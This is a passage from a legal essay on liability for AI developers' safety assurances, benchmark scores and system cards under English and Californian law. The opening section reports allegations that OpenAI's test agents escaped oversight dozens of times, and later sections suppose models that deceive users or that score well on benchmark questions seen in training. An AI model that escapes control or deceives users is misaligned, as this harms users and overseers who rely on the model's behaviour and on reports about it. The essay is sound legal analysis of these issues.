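| It monitored its models robustly | Mostly opinion, because "robust" has no fixed meaning | OpenAI had no reasonable grounds for thinking the monitoring was good |
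| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | Mostly fact | Tests ran for long periods with nobody, and no working system, watching |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | Opinion | OpenAI removed safeguards for experiments and had no reasonable grounds for thinking this was appropriate |

The third assurance is the most open to challenge because "constant", like "Level 4" in the Cruise case, can be checked against what happened. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the July incident OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If staff ignored the signs, they might have known that the assurances were false, which in England would support a claim for deceit. If they missed the signs, they may have been honest, but the claim of constant oversight could still be untrue.

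The date of an assurance also matters. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This would count heavily against an assurance given after most of those episodes, if OpenAI knew about them, but much less against one given years earlier. Bonta also acknowledges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But readers can't learn from a general warning about the technology that the company's own test environments are leaking, and the warning may reassure them that the company has the problem under control.

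The complaint's title page cites two California laws, but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" is much broader here than in English law. In *Kasky v Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court repeated that the state's consumer laws cover advertising that is true but likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that any particular customer believed the assurances and lost money.

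*Kasky* also bears on whether statements about safety are commercial speech. In press releases and letters, Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. It argued that these statements were contributions to a public debate and had full protection as free speech. The court held that they could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. OpenAI may well argue that its remarks about safety belong to a debate about AI, but after *Kasky* that would be hard to maintain for a specific claim about how the company tests its models.

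The second law concerns public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with the rights of the community, and it doesn't require a false statement. Bonta could therefore win by showing that OpenAI's testing was dangerous, without the court deciding whether its assurances were misleading. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

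OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. None of this directly answers the claim that earlier assurances were misleading. If other developers had the same problem, that might help show that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable by industry standards, but a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it, even if none of its rivals do.

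Four days before Bonta filed his suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants. Irreplaceable and three other nonprofits are seeking a court order under the same consumer law. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which may be difficult for organisations that mainly complain of a danger to everyone.

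## Which readers count, and whether they must have been misled

Anyone who sues for misrepresentation in England must connect their loss to the statement. Lawyers call this connection reliance, and the fullest recent account of it is in the Privy Council's *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd (Appellant) v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025). The Privy Council is the final court of appeal for Bermuda and several other places, and most of its judges also sit in the UK Supreme Court. Lord Leggatt's judgment divides reliance into two parts. The statement must have caused the claimant to hold a false belief ("reliance in belief"), and that belief must have led the claimant to act in a way that caused a loss ("reliance in action").

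Suppose a programmer sees "75.4 on DeepSWE", assumes that the score belongs to the version on sale, and subscribes. She relied on the score in forming that belief, but if she would have subscribed anyway because the model was cheap, she probably can't get damages. Foxton thinks the better view is that every claimant who wants damages must show that they would have acted differently but for the misstatement. The court starts by asking what she would have done if the developer had not made it. Judges readily infer that a statement designed to win a contract helped to win it, which makes her case somewhat easier to prove.

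The law is unsettled on whether a reader must have believed the statement. In *Zurich v Hayward* (2016), an insurer suspected that an injured man was exaggerating but settled his claim because a court might believe him. The insurer later found proof, and the UK Supreme Court let it undo the settlement. Foxton doubts that the traditional rule, that a claimant in deceit must have been deceived, can survive this decision, yet the Privy Council still listed belief as an element of deceit in 2025. A company that distrusted a benchmark score but bought the model because the score would impress its own customers might therefore be able to cancel the contract, but its claim for damages would be much more doubtful.

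A reader cannot sue over a statement they took no notice of. In a 2020 case before Foxton J, a leasing company had insisted on a letter from a school confirming that the school had the power to sign the lease. There would have been no lease without the letter, but the company could not sue over it because it had not influenced the company's view of the risk. A purchasing department that requires a system card from every AI supplier and then files the cards unread would be in much the same position.

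### The dispute over conscious awareness

For about 15 years, English law appeared to require claimants to have thought about what a statement implied, which people rarely do. The judges who developed this requirement cited *Smith v Chadwick* (1884), another prospectus case. The prospectus gave the output of an ironworks as more than £1 million a year, which could mean either that the works had produced that much or that it could produce that much. The statement was false only in the first sense. Smith gave no evidence of how he had understood it, so the House of Lords rejected his claim.

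In *Raiffeisen v RBS* (2010), a dispute over a loan, Mr Justice Christopher Clarke turned this into a general requirement that a claimant show it had understood the defendant to be making the representation. In *Marme v NatWest Markets* (2019), Mr Justice Picken said that a claimant must have given "some contemporaneous conscious thought" to the fact that the defendant was implying something. He worried that without this requirement a defendant could be liable for merely staying silent.

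*Leeds City Council v Barclays* (2021) shows how harsh the requirement could be. Several councils had taken loans with interest tied to LIBOR, a rate calculated from figures that banks submitted. They alleged that Barclays had implied it was honestly playing its part in setting LIBOR. Barclays asked the court to throw out the claims before trial, so Mrs Justice Cockerill assumed that the bank had fraudulently implied this. She still threw them out, because the councils had taken the rate's honesty for granted and did not say that they had thought about it when they borrowed.

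Later that year, in *Crossley v Volkswagen*, Mr Justice Waksman refused to do the same to car buyers who said they had been deceived about diesel emissions. He pointed to *Gordon v Selico* (1986), in which the buyer of a flat won because the seller had covered up dry rot. The buyer could hardly have been thinking about a representation that there was no rot.

The facts of *Ivanishvili* made the problem hard to avoid. On Credit Suisse's advice, Bidzina Ivanishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, put about $750 million into two life insurance policies. His relationship manager, Patrice Lescaudron, was dealing with the money fraudulently. By recommending the policies, Lescaudron had implied that he did not intend to do so. Ivanishvili gave no evidence that he had thought about this implied statement, and few clients would ask themselves whether their banker was implying that he did not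 intend to defraud them.

The Privy Council held that a claimant in deceit does not have to be aware of the representation or understand that the defendant made it. Leggatt compared two cab drivers whose passengers plan to run off without paying. One driver consciously reasons that a person who hails a cab is promising to pay, while the other gives it no thought. Leggatt considered it unreasonable, and "a charter for fraudsters", to compensate only the first.

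He also rejected the idea that a person who acts on an assumption can't be relying on a representation. A claimant can be relying on one if people would naturally make that assumption in response to what the defendant said or did. The defendant is not liable if the claimant arrived at the assumption independently. This keeps misrepresentation distinct from pure omission, since the defendant must have done something to cause the false belief.

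*Smith v Chadwick* still governs ambiguous statements. If a score is misleading on only one of two plausible readings, the buyer must still show that they read it that way. In a claim for deceit, the developer must also have intended that reading, so a buyer who misreads an honest chart in an unusual way will lose.

### How much authority the decision has

The Privy Council said it was stating the law of England and Wales as well as Bermuda's, but its decisions don't normally bind English courts. Since 2016 it has been able to direct English courts to follow a particular ruling. It used that power in another Bermudian appeal in 2025 to abolish an old rule about shareholders' access to a company's legal advice, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Litigation* explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Ignorance is bliss* treats *Ivanishvili* as very persuasive but not directly binding. Ivanishvili's misrepresentation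 claim failed in the end because he brought it after Georgia's three-year time limit, so the ruling on awareness did not determine the outcome of that claim.

Even so, an English judge would probably follow it. Five senior judges decided it unanimously after full argument, and the English decisions they rejected were all by single High Court judges. No known English judgment from 2026 has decided a deceit claim on this basis. The nearest is perhaps *Segulah v Tripathi*, from April, in which the High Court allowed an investor to add implied representations to its deceit claim. According to Solicitors Journal's *Segulah Medical Acceleration v Tripathi*, the investor alleges that a phone call implied that certain investment funds were legitimate. But the judge decided only that the investor could argue the point, and it may still lose at trial.

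### Barclays and the bank from San Marino

The closest English case to a dispute over a benchmark score is *Cassa di Risparmio di San Marino v Barclays* (2011). Mr Justice Henshaw describes it in a lecture, *The Not-So-Elusive Representation* (Henshaw, 2026). He has an interest in the case because he was a junior barrister for the losing side, led by George Leggatt, who later wrote the *Ivanishvili* judgment.

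A provincial bank in San Marino bought notes from Barclays. Their payout depended on defaults in a collection of other investments, each of which depended on defaults in its own collection of debts. Credit rating agencies had given the notes their top rating, AAA, which indicated a risk of default close to zero over five years. But the San Marino bank said Barclays had itself modelled the chance of default over the notes' lifetime at around 30%, which would normally mean a junk rating.

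The two figures could differ so much because of how the agencies calculated risk. They gave every debt with the same rating the same chance of default, based on historical data. Investors saw some of these debts as riskier than others and demanded more interest on them. According to the San Marino bank, Barclays had filled the notes with debts from the riskiest end of each rating band. This made the notes more profitable for Barclays without affecting their AAA rating.

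A small increase in each loan's chance of default can greatly increase the risk to investors. Suppose a note is linked to 100 loans and its buyers lose money if four or more default. If each loan independently has a 1% chance of defaulting, the buyers will lose money about 2% of the time. If someone picks loans that each have a 3% chance, they will lose money about 35% of the time. An agency that assumed 1% for every loan in the band would give both notes the same rating.

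Mr Justice Hamblen rejected the claim. He accepted Barclays' evidence that borrowers default much less often than the market's interest rates imply, and concluded that the debts Barclays had picked were not necessarily riskier than their ratings indicated. Henshaw remarks that this conclusion "might be debated". The San Marino bank also had not relied on any implied claim about risk. Its witness, Mr Montanari, agreed that Barclays' salesman had said only that the notes were AAA. The two had never discussed the risk of default, because Montanari's bank took AAA to mean safe.

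| What the San Marino bank had to prove | What the judge found in 2011 | What the 2025 decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays implied that the notes were as safe as an AAA rating suggests | It had only stated the rating | Nothing directly |
| The notes were riskier than that | Not proved | Nothing |
| Barclays knew this | Barclays had not been deceitful | Nothing |
| The bank relied on what Barclays implied | No, it had only assumed that AAA meant safe | The bank could argue that anyone would naturally assume this on hearing the rating |

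Henshaw thinks the bank could now make the argument about reliance. Montanari's evidence, which was so damaging in 2011, might even help, because it shows exactly what he believed and that the rating was the reason. But the bank would still lose unless it could also change the judge's mind about the risk.

### A score in place of the rating

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 75% on a public coding benchmark. The developer had trained the model on many tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's, and the model scored 45% on the developer's own unpublished set of new tasks. A salesman tells a software company only that the model "scored 75". The company's manager later testifies, much like Montanari, that nobody mentioned other tasks and that she took 75 to mean just that the model was good at coding.

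She would probably lose on reliance under the approach in *Leeds*, but she has a reasonable case after *Ivanishvili*, because most people who hear a score naturally assume that the model would do about as well on similar tasks, and the developer published the score to impress them. But if she had assumed that the model would complete 75% of her own company's work, that would be closer to an independent mistake, since the developer had never seen that work.

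The next issue would be whether the implied claim was false, which was Barclays's strongest point. The developer could say that its private tasks were unusually hard, so 45% was too pessimistic. In the 2011 Barclays case, a gap between an internal figure and a published one was not enough to prove falsity, though it looked bad. The company would need evidence about which set of tasks was more like ordinary programming.

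A credit rating of AAA has a settled meaning as a measure of default risk, whereas a benchmark score of 75 has no agreed meaning outside the test, so a developer can more easily deny having implied anything. However, independent agencies rated the notes, while a developer often runs the test itself and chooses which results to publish. If the score does imply something, the developer can hardly attribute that implication to someone else.

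The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) offers another comparison, because it concerned cars that polluted less in official tests than on the road. About 1.6 million claimants argued that manufacturers had fitted illegal "defeat devices". The court ruled in July that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it, so higher emissions on the road were not enough on their own.

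That ruling was about emissions legislation, and the next trial, listed for October, was to cover only compensation for breach of contract and statutory duty, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). So neither trial was about what car buyers believed. But a judge might take a similar view of benchmarks. Nearly every model does somewhat worse in ordinary use than in tests, so a buyer would have a much stronger case with evidence that the developer deliberately built the model for the test.

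### Businesses that choose from a chart

Of all readers, a business that picks a model from a launch chart and signs a contract with the developer has the best claim. The developer made the chart for customers like this one, and under the Misrepresentation Act the business doesn't have to prove dishonesty. It does have to show that the chart affected the decision of someone who saw it. An internal memo recommending the model because of its score would be very useful evidence.

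Some businesses may have no human reader, because they let software choose the model. Suppose a company's program reads a leaderboard each morning and sends its coding work to whichever model has the highest score. The Privy Council accepted that a fraudster can deceive a machine. The company could satisfy the reliance requirement by showing that it assumed the information going into the program was true and acted on that assumption.

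A recent case shows the limits of this. Denmark's tax authority sued in London to recover about £1.4 billion it had paid out in invalid tax refunds. It lost in 2025 and has asked for permission to appeal. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority seeking recovery* explains that the authority's systems paid whenever the paperwork was formally correct, and that no official had accepted the statements in it as true. A company that wants to be able to sue should therefore probably record that its program is meant to find the best model, and that someone checked that the scores were a sensible way to do so.

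### Investors who never read the report

The developer must also have aimed the statement at people like the claimant. William Peek lost *Peek v Gurney* on this point, because the prospectus offered new shares and he had bought existing ones. A benchmark chart on a product page is aimed at customers, so someone who bought shares in the developer after seeing it might lose for the same reason, unless the company had also shown the chart to investors. A customer who buys access through a reseller has a better chance if the developer intended the reseller to pass the score on. Foxton admits that the limits here are "not entirely clear".

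Section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act also lets investors in UK-listed companies sue over misleading company information. They must show that they relied on the information, and judges disagree about whether an investor who has read nothing can do so. The question matters because many funds buy every share in an index. In *Allianz v Barclays* (2024), shareholders complained that Barclays had misled the market about a private share-trading system. Some had read the bank's statements, others had heard about them indirectly, and a third group had relied only on the share price, which they said reflected the false information. The judge held that investors must have read or considered the information, or heard about it from someone else, and struck out the third group's claims. The law firm Quinn Emanuel values those claims at about £332 million.

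In *Standard Chartered* (2025), another judge faced nearly 950 claims of this kind, worth £762 million, according to Stephenson Harwood's *High Court resists early strike out of common reliance claims*. He wasn't convinced that the Barclays decision was wrong, but he thought the law was still developing and left the point for trial. No higher court decided the point in either case. RPC's *Statutory securities claims* reports that Barclays settled in December 2024 and Standard Chartered a year later, shortly before its appeal.

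The decision in *Ivanishvili* has encouraged investors. Lanceley, McGowan and Otter argue in *What impact will the recent Privy Council decision in a case concerning reliance and deceit have on s90A FSMA claims* that a company which dishonestly conceals a fact from the market acts much like the seller who covered up dry rot. A fund that tracks an index may reasonably assume that the price reflects honest information, just as someone buying a flat assumes that a clean wall is sound.

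The comparison is imperfect because the flat buyer at least looked at the flat, while a tracker fund reads nothing the company has written. Leggatt himself said that a claimant who doesn't know about the defendant's conduct generally has no claim, particularly if the conduct consisted of words. Henshaw also points out that the courts must first decide whether reliance in section 90A has the same meaning as in deceit. Until they do, an investor suing over an AI developer's annual report has a safer claim if they have read it.

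US law makes it easier for investors to sue over a misleading statement they haven't read. US courts presume that a public misstatement affects the share price and that investors rely on that price, although the company can try to disprove this. US law also governs the share offering for which Anthropic filed in October 2026. People who buy in that offering can generally sue over a misleading registration document without showing that they read it. Section 90A would not help them unless Anthropic's shares also traded in the UK.

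### Regulators and people who bought nothing

A regulator that reads a system card closely and is misled by it may still have no claim. If the card persuades officials that a model needs no further testing, they have believed it and acted on it, but the regulator itself has usually lost nothing. It has to use whatever powers its legislation gives it. A public body that buys a model, by contrast, can sue as a customer.

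A member of the public who bought nothing has an even weaker claim. Someone who read that a model's risk was low, felt reassured and did nothing has lost nothing. If a criminal later uses the model to empty their bank account, they have lost money, but the system card didn't cause them to do anything that led to the loss.

In rare cases, one person can recover because a misstatement misled another. In *Ministry of Housing v Sharp* (1970), a council employee carelessly certified that land was free of a charge in the ministry's favour. The buyer relied on the certificate, the ministry lost its money, and the Court of Appeal allowed the ministry to claim. But the certificate had ended the ministry's specific right over the land. A system card published to the world does not affect anyone's rights so directly, and a person harmed by a model would do better to argue that the developer was negligent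 in releasing it.

### Consumers and the 2024 Act

A consumer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot could in theory sue for misrepresentation, but hardly anyone would go to court over so little. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 makes it possible to act without finding a consumer who was misled. Since April 2025 the Act has banned traders from making misleading statements or omissions that are likely to lead the average consumer to take a decision about a product that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Accurate information can break this rule if its overall presentation is deceptive.

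The average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If a trader aims its advertising at a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group. Suppose a developer advertises a $20 plan with a score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from a setting the plan doesn't include. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, would have to show that the average subscriber would probably take the score to be for the plan, and that this was likely to affect their decision to subscribe. It would not need a witness who had seen the score. Most people have never heard of DeepSWE, so an advertisement to the general public might not break the rule. One aimed at hobbyist programmers is riskier because they are more likely to choose a model for its coding score, although they are also more likely to notice a label such as "max".

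The CMA can decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, a far greater threat to a developer than a few claims for $20. But the Act protects only people acting mainly outside their trade or profession, so a freelance programmer who subscribes for work is probably not covered. Consumers who want their own money back must still show that the misleading practice was a significant factor in their decision, which is a form of individual reliance.

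In November 2025, the CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers, into how eight companies presented their prices online. No UK regulator is known to have taken action against an AI developer over a benchmark score or a system card.

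## Where accurate but selective reporting escapes the rule

A customer who read a launch chart closely and lost money because of it has no claim unless the chart was untrue. English judges have left several kinds of accurate but unhelpful statement outside the untrue-statement rule, or at least outside the law of deceit. Much of the selective reporting in system cards fits one of these kinds.

### Silence

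In *Turner v Green* (1895), a solicitor learned by telegram of a ruling in the other side's favour shortly before a meeting to settle the lawsuit. He kept quiet about it, the two sides agreed terms, and the judge held the other side to the settlement. Case notes by NWTF (2012) on Lancashire County Council's website explain that the silence, "although misleading, could not be construed as a statement". Similarly, in *Hamilton v Allied Domecq* (2007), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, Lord Rodger held that a party's failure to speak on a point the other side considers important is not enough for a claim (Jackson, 2007, *Silence is golden*).

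Suppose a school buys a model whose system card covers coding, translation and cyberattacks, but not how the model responds to suicidal teenagers. The developer may never have tested this, or may have tested it and disliked the results. Either way, if nothing in the card touches on the subject, the card contains no false statement about it, even if the developer knows that schools care about little else. This would change if the card included the sentence "We tested the model for the main risks to users."

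This protection ends once the speaker addresses the subject. *Should an Innocent Half-Truth Be an Actionable Misrepresentation* (Biggs, 2011) describes the sale of a lunch bar in New Zealand. The buyer asked about competition, and the seller's agent replied that the nearest was half a mile away. This was true, but the agent knew that someone was converting nearby premises into another lunch bar. The judge held that the answer was a misrepresentation.

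Conduct can also amount to a statement. Henshaw discusses *Spice Girls v Aprilia* (2002), in which all five members of the group took part in photoshoots for a sponsor after Geri Halliwell had said she was leaving. The Court of Appeal held that taking part implied they knew of no member who had declared an intention to leave. By the same reasoning, a developer that starts advertising a feature after deciding to withdraw it the next month could hardly defend itself by saying it never mentioned the withdrawal.

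### Vague praise

In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the sale particulars described some of an estate's land as "fertile and improvable", although part of it was so poor that its occupiers had abandoned it. Lord Justice Turner dismissed this as "a mere flourishing description by an auctioneer". He would have let the buyer out of the contract for such words only in an extreme case, such as if much of the land had been under water. But the particulars also stated that farms on the estate had tenants, and left out that the tenants had given notice to quit. The buyer could refuse to complete the purchase because of this half-truth.

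Much of the language in launch posts is of the "fertile and improvable" kind. Nobody could prove that a model is not "powerful" or "thoughtfully designed". "Our most honest model yet" is riskier, because it compares the model with earlier ones that the developer has tested. If the previous model deceived users in 2% of test conversations and the new one did so in 3%, the claim contradicts the developer's own figures. Turner was also making an allowance for auctioneers, whom nobody expects to be restrained. Readers may take the same adjective more seriously in a system card, because they regard it as a technical report.

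### Forecasts and intentions

A forecast is not untrue just because it turns out wrong, nor is a plan untrue just because the speaker later fails to carry it out. But a stated intention is untrue if the speaker does not hold it, as the Court of Appeal decided in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors issued a circular asking the public for a loan, which they said would be used to finish alterations to the company's buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish. In fact they wanted the money to pay the company's pressing debts. They argued that they had only stated an intention. Lord Justice Bowen replied that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the directors lost.

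A system card may state that the developer plans to publish an outside laboratory's test results by June. That statement is true when the developer makes it, even if the laboratory later falls behind, but it is false if the developer has already cancelled the tests.

The outcome is less clear if the developer sincerely plans the tests, changes its mind in April and leaves the sentence online. In *DPP v Ray*, a criminal case that Henshaw also discusses, diners ordered a meal, ate it, decided not to pay and ran off when the waiter went into the kitchen. The House of Lords treated the implied promise to pay as a statement that continued throughout the meal, and restored the conviction of one of them. But in *Wales v Wadham* (1977), a wife had honestly told her husband that she would never remarry. She changed her mind before they agreed a divorce settlement, and the judge held that she did not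 have to tell him. Given this uncertainty, a cautious developer would delete the sentence when its plans changed.

### Ambiguous statements

When a sentence has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, liability in deceit can depend on how the speaker understood it. Under *Akerhielm v De Mare* (1959), people are not liable in deceit if they honestly believed their statement as they understood it. The case concerned a company circular that said investors in Denmark had already subscribed about a third of the capital. The Privy Council added that a defendant's supposed meaning could be so far from the natural one that no court would believe anyone had held it.

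The Court of Appeal applied the same rule in *Gross v Lewis Hillman* (1969). The sellers of a shop in Stockport wrote two letters to a prospective buyer about its tenant, a wool company. They said the company dated from 1928 and had branches in three other towns. In fact it had been dormant for years, two brothers had just bought it, and the branches had not opened yet. Within months it was insolvent. The trial judge had examined each claim separately and found no fraud. The appeal judges said he should have read the letters together, and that they gave the false impression that the company had traded successfully for years. The sellers still won, because two of the three judges were not convinced that the man behind the letters had intended to give that impression.

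So a court can find an overall impression false, as Lord Halsbury did with the gold mine, and still reject the claim of deceit. A system card might state that "independent experts tested the model before release". The developer's staff may mean that experts tested an early version, while most readers will think the experts tested the released version. If the staff never noticed the second meaning, they have not committed deceit.

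Ambiguity protects honest developers from a claim of deceit, but it doesn't make their statements true, and it is a much weaker defence to other claims. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the developer would need reasonable grounds for believing the statement in the sense that a reasonable reader would give it.

### Footnotes and disclaimers

Estates Gazette reports a Court of Appeal case about auction particulars that included the words "Wine Bar". The sellers argued that the particulars described the building and lease correctly, and that "Wine Bar" referred only to the use the lease permitted. But the tenant was not running a wine bar, there was no licence for one, and the business was in a worse state than the description suggested. The court held that the general thrust of the particulars was misleading despite the correct details, and that the buyer could cancel the purchase.

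A qualification is therefore most useful when it explains the headline and readers will see it. Suppose a chart shows that a model blocks 99% of attempts to extract information about weapons, but the developer tested only attempts in English. Writing "English only" in the chart's caption would probably be enough. Putting the same words on page 140, under "Sampling procedure", probably would not, because readers of the chart would have no reason to look there. Even the caption might not be enough if the chart were headed "Protection worldwide" and the developer had also tested other languages and found that the model blocked 60% of attempts in them.

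The type of customer matters too. According to a Mondaq article about company sales, a claimant must prove deceit from "the full transaction record", not from isolated extracts. A large customer whose engineers spent a month on the system card would struggle to complain about a chart that the card clearly explained, while a programmer who saw only the chart has a better case.

A general disclaimer such as "Benchmark results may not reflect real-world performance" is less useful than a specific one, because a reader learns nothing about languages from it. Some documents include a broader disclaimer that they make no representations at all. In *Veranova v Johnson Matthey* (2025), the sellers of a health business had written that their disclosures "shall not imply any representation". According to Macfarlanes' *Court entertains argument that statements in draft disclosure letter amounted to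 misrepresentations*, the judge noted that such words may not exclude liability for fraud and let the buyer's claim go to trial, deciding only that it was arguable.

A disclaimer can be a stronger defence against a claim of carelessness. In *Cramaso LLP v Ogilvie-Grant, Earl of Seafield and Others* (2014), a Scottish case, the UK Supreme Court listed an effective disclaimer among the things that may prevent a duty of care from arising. In England, though, a contract term that excludes liability for misrepresentation must also be reasonable.

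### When a true statement becomes false

In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his medical practice said that it took £2,000 a year. This was true when he said it, but he then fell ill, many of his patients went elsewhere, and the practice was virtually worthless by the time of the sale. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the buyers. Bigwood, in *Pre-contractual misrepresentation and the limits of the principle in With v O'Flanagan*, calls a true statement becoming false in this way "supervening falsification". A statement made to persuade someone to sign a contract normally continues until they sign, so the speaker remains responsible for it until then and can't safely stay silent if it becomes untrue.

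The same responsibility applies when a speaker discovers that an honest statement was wrong all along. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Cramaso* that a speaker who does not disclose this may have to pay damages.

Suppose a developer announces in March that its model answered 338 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, or 67.6%. In June its researchers find that 100 of the questions, with their answers, were in the training data. The model got 98 of those right but only 240 of the other 400, which is 60%. The 67.6% figure is still an accurate count, but readers took it as a measure of how well the model answers questions it has not seen before, and in that sense it was never true.

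From June the developer must correct the score before the next customer relies on it. If it knowingly leaves the score unexplained, it risks a claim in deceit from those who sign up afterwards. Someone who signed up in April cannot complain about the failure to correct it in June, but may be able to cancel the contract, or claim damages unless the developer had reasonable grounds for believing the score in April. A developer that had never searched its training data for the test questions might struggle to show that it did. (Monthly subscriptions complicate this, because a renewal may or may not be a new contract.)

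There is some dispute over whether facts the speaker doesn't know can turn an accurate statement into a half-truth. In a New Zealand case, a seller described land as "presently available for development", unaware of a privately owned drainage tunnel beneath it. The judge held that the description was still true, because the buyer could develop the land despite the tunnel. She added that failing to disclose facts one doesn't know could not be a misrepresentation. Biggs argues that this second point was a mistake, since a statement is equally false whether or not the speaker knows what it leaves out. Biggs's argument is the stronger one in England, because English law has long allowed people to cancel contracts over wholly innocent misrepresentations.

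Updating a model can produce a genuine case of supervening falsification, in which a statement that was true when made later becomes false. Suppose a card published in March correctly reports that the model refuses 97% of requests for help with fraud. In July the developer updates the model without changing its name, and the rate falls to 85%. If the product page still links to the March card, customers who sign up in August will assume that the model they are buying refuses 97% of these requests. The developer has to correct the card or make clear that it is out of date.

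But some statements expire. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of a representation whose time limit has passed. A card headed "Version 1.0, tested in March" probably covers only that version, so the developer can keep it in an archive. Foxton accepts that "there must be some limit on the continuing life of a representation" but finds it hard to say what the limit should be.

A correction also has to reach the people who need it. If the developer quietly replaces 97% with 85% on its website, new readers will see the right figure, but a hospital that downloaded the card in March and is still negotiating in August will have the old one. The developer should tell the hospital directly.

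### Verdicts on nine practices

No court has ruled on any of the practices in this table. The verdicts are inferences from the cases discussed so far, on the assumption that each missing fact is material. They cover only whether the developer's statement is untrue, and a claim could still fail for other reasons, such as lack of reliance.

| What the developer did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
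| Ran no test for a risk and did not mention the risk | Probably outside the rule | Nothing in the card is about that risk |
| Reported one test of a risk but left out another with a worse result | Uncertain | The card is untrue if the worse result contradicts what it says about the risk |
| Showed only favourable benchmarks, with no general claim | Uncertain | Readers expect a seller to choose, but may expect more balance from a system card |
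| Showed only favourable benchmarks and claimed to lead "across leading benchmarks" | Probably caught | The claim covers more than the results shown |
| Presented the best score among many versions as the model's normal score | Probably caught | Part of the score is luck, and readers will expect the model to repeat it |
| Compared models at unequal settings and disclosed this in small print | Uncertain | It depends on whether readers would see the small print, and whether it explains the chart or contradicts it |
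| Compared models at unequal settings without disclosing it | Probably caught | A ranking implies that the models ran under similar conditions |
| Removed details for security reasons and marked the gap | Probably outside the rule | Readers know that something is missing |
| Left an outdated card online as the description of the current model | Probably caught | Customers will take it to describe what they are buying |

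The verdict on security redactions would change if the remaining text gave a false impression of what the developer had removed. METR's review suggests this may have happened with Anthropic's account of its monitoring.

### A table of favourable benchmarks

Suppose a developer runs 12 well-known coding benchmarks on its new model, which beats its main rival on four and loses on eight. The developer publishes a table of only the four wins. Every score is accurate, and both models ran at the same settings, which the table gives in full.

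How much the table proves depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran. If two models are equally good and each has an even chance of winning any benchmark, the new one will win four out of four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), but it will win at least four out of 12 about 93% of the time. Even a clearly worse model, with a 30% chance of winning each benchmark, will win at least four out of 12 about half the time. (These figures treat the benchmarks as independent. In reality, a model that does well on one coding test tends to do well on others.) A table of four wins is therefore fairly good evidence that the new model is better if the developer ran four tests and almost worthless if it ran 12, and readers can't tell from the table how many it ran.

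*Cramaso* is the best precedent for calling such a table untrue. The owners of Castle Grant, a moor in the Scottish Highlands, wanted to lease out its grouse shooting. Erskine, a prospective tenant, worried that they had planned so much shooting for 2006 that too few birds would survive to breed. He then received an email written by the estate's chief executive, which gave that year's grouse counts and a population estimate based on them. The email did not mention that the counts came from the parts of the moor thought to have the most grouse. Erskine took the lease through a new partnership and later discovered that there were far fewer birds than he had believed.

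The trial judge held that the email falsely implied that the counts were representative of the moor. The chief executive had been honest but negligent, since he had no basis for this claim and had not checked it. The UK Supreme Court held the owners liable to the partnership for any loss it had suffered.

A benchmark, like a grouse count, samples something too large to measure in full, and only the supplier knows where the samples came from. The trial judge stressed that the estate's managers had, or would seem to have, far more detailed knowledge of the moor than anyone else, and a developer is in the same position with an unreleased model. On this view, someone who publishes four coding scores to persuade people that a model is good at coding implies that the four give a fair picture.

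But the email also gave an estimate for the whole moor, which was well above the true number of birds. A table of four scores gives no estimate of how the model does on other tests. The chief executive was also trying to reassure one man about a particular worry, whereas a launch table is an advertisement. People who rent moors presumably expect a count to be representative, but they don't expect that of an advertisement. As Jackson says, sellers emphasise the attractive features of a deal and say little about the rest, whether they are selling companies or carpets in a Turkish bazaar.

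The English judgment in *Jaffé v Greybull* (2024) also suggests that a statement can withhold information without being false. In 2016 Greybull, the investment firm that owned Monarch Airlines, announced that a £165 million investment in the airline had come from its shareholders. Most of the money had come indirectly from Boeing, through a restructured deal. Farrar's Building, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes Mrs Justice Cockerill as saying that the announcement "told half the truth". She nevertheless refused to find it false to say that Boeing was neither a lender nor a shareholder. The case is weak authority, though, because the main dispute was about what Greybull's representative had said at a meeting.

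In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, the directors' circular mentioned a £21,500 mortgage on the company's property but left out a second, for £5,000. Lord Justice Bowen thought that naming one mortgage implied there was no other, but he was not satisfied that the directors had done this dishonestly. Lord Justice Cotton said he would not have held them liable merely for leaving it out.

Bowen's inference is sensible for mortgages, because a lender who reads about the debts on a property wants to know all of them. It would apply equally well to a system card section headed "Known limitations". If the developer listed three limitations and left out a worse one, readers would probably be wrong about the model in the way Bowen described. The inference is much less natural for a list of successes, because a reader who sees four benchmarks does not conclude that the developer ran only four.

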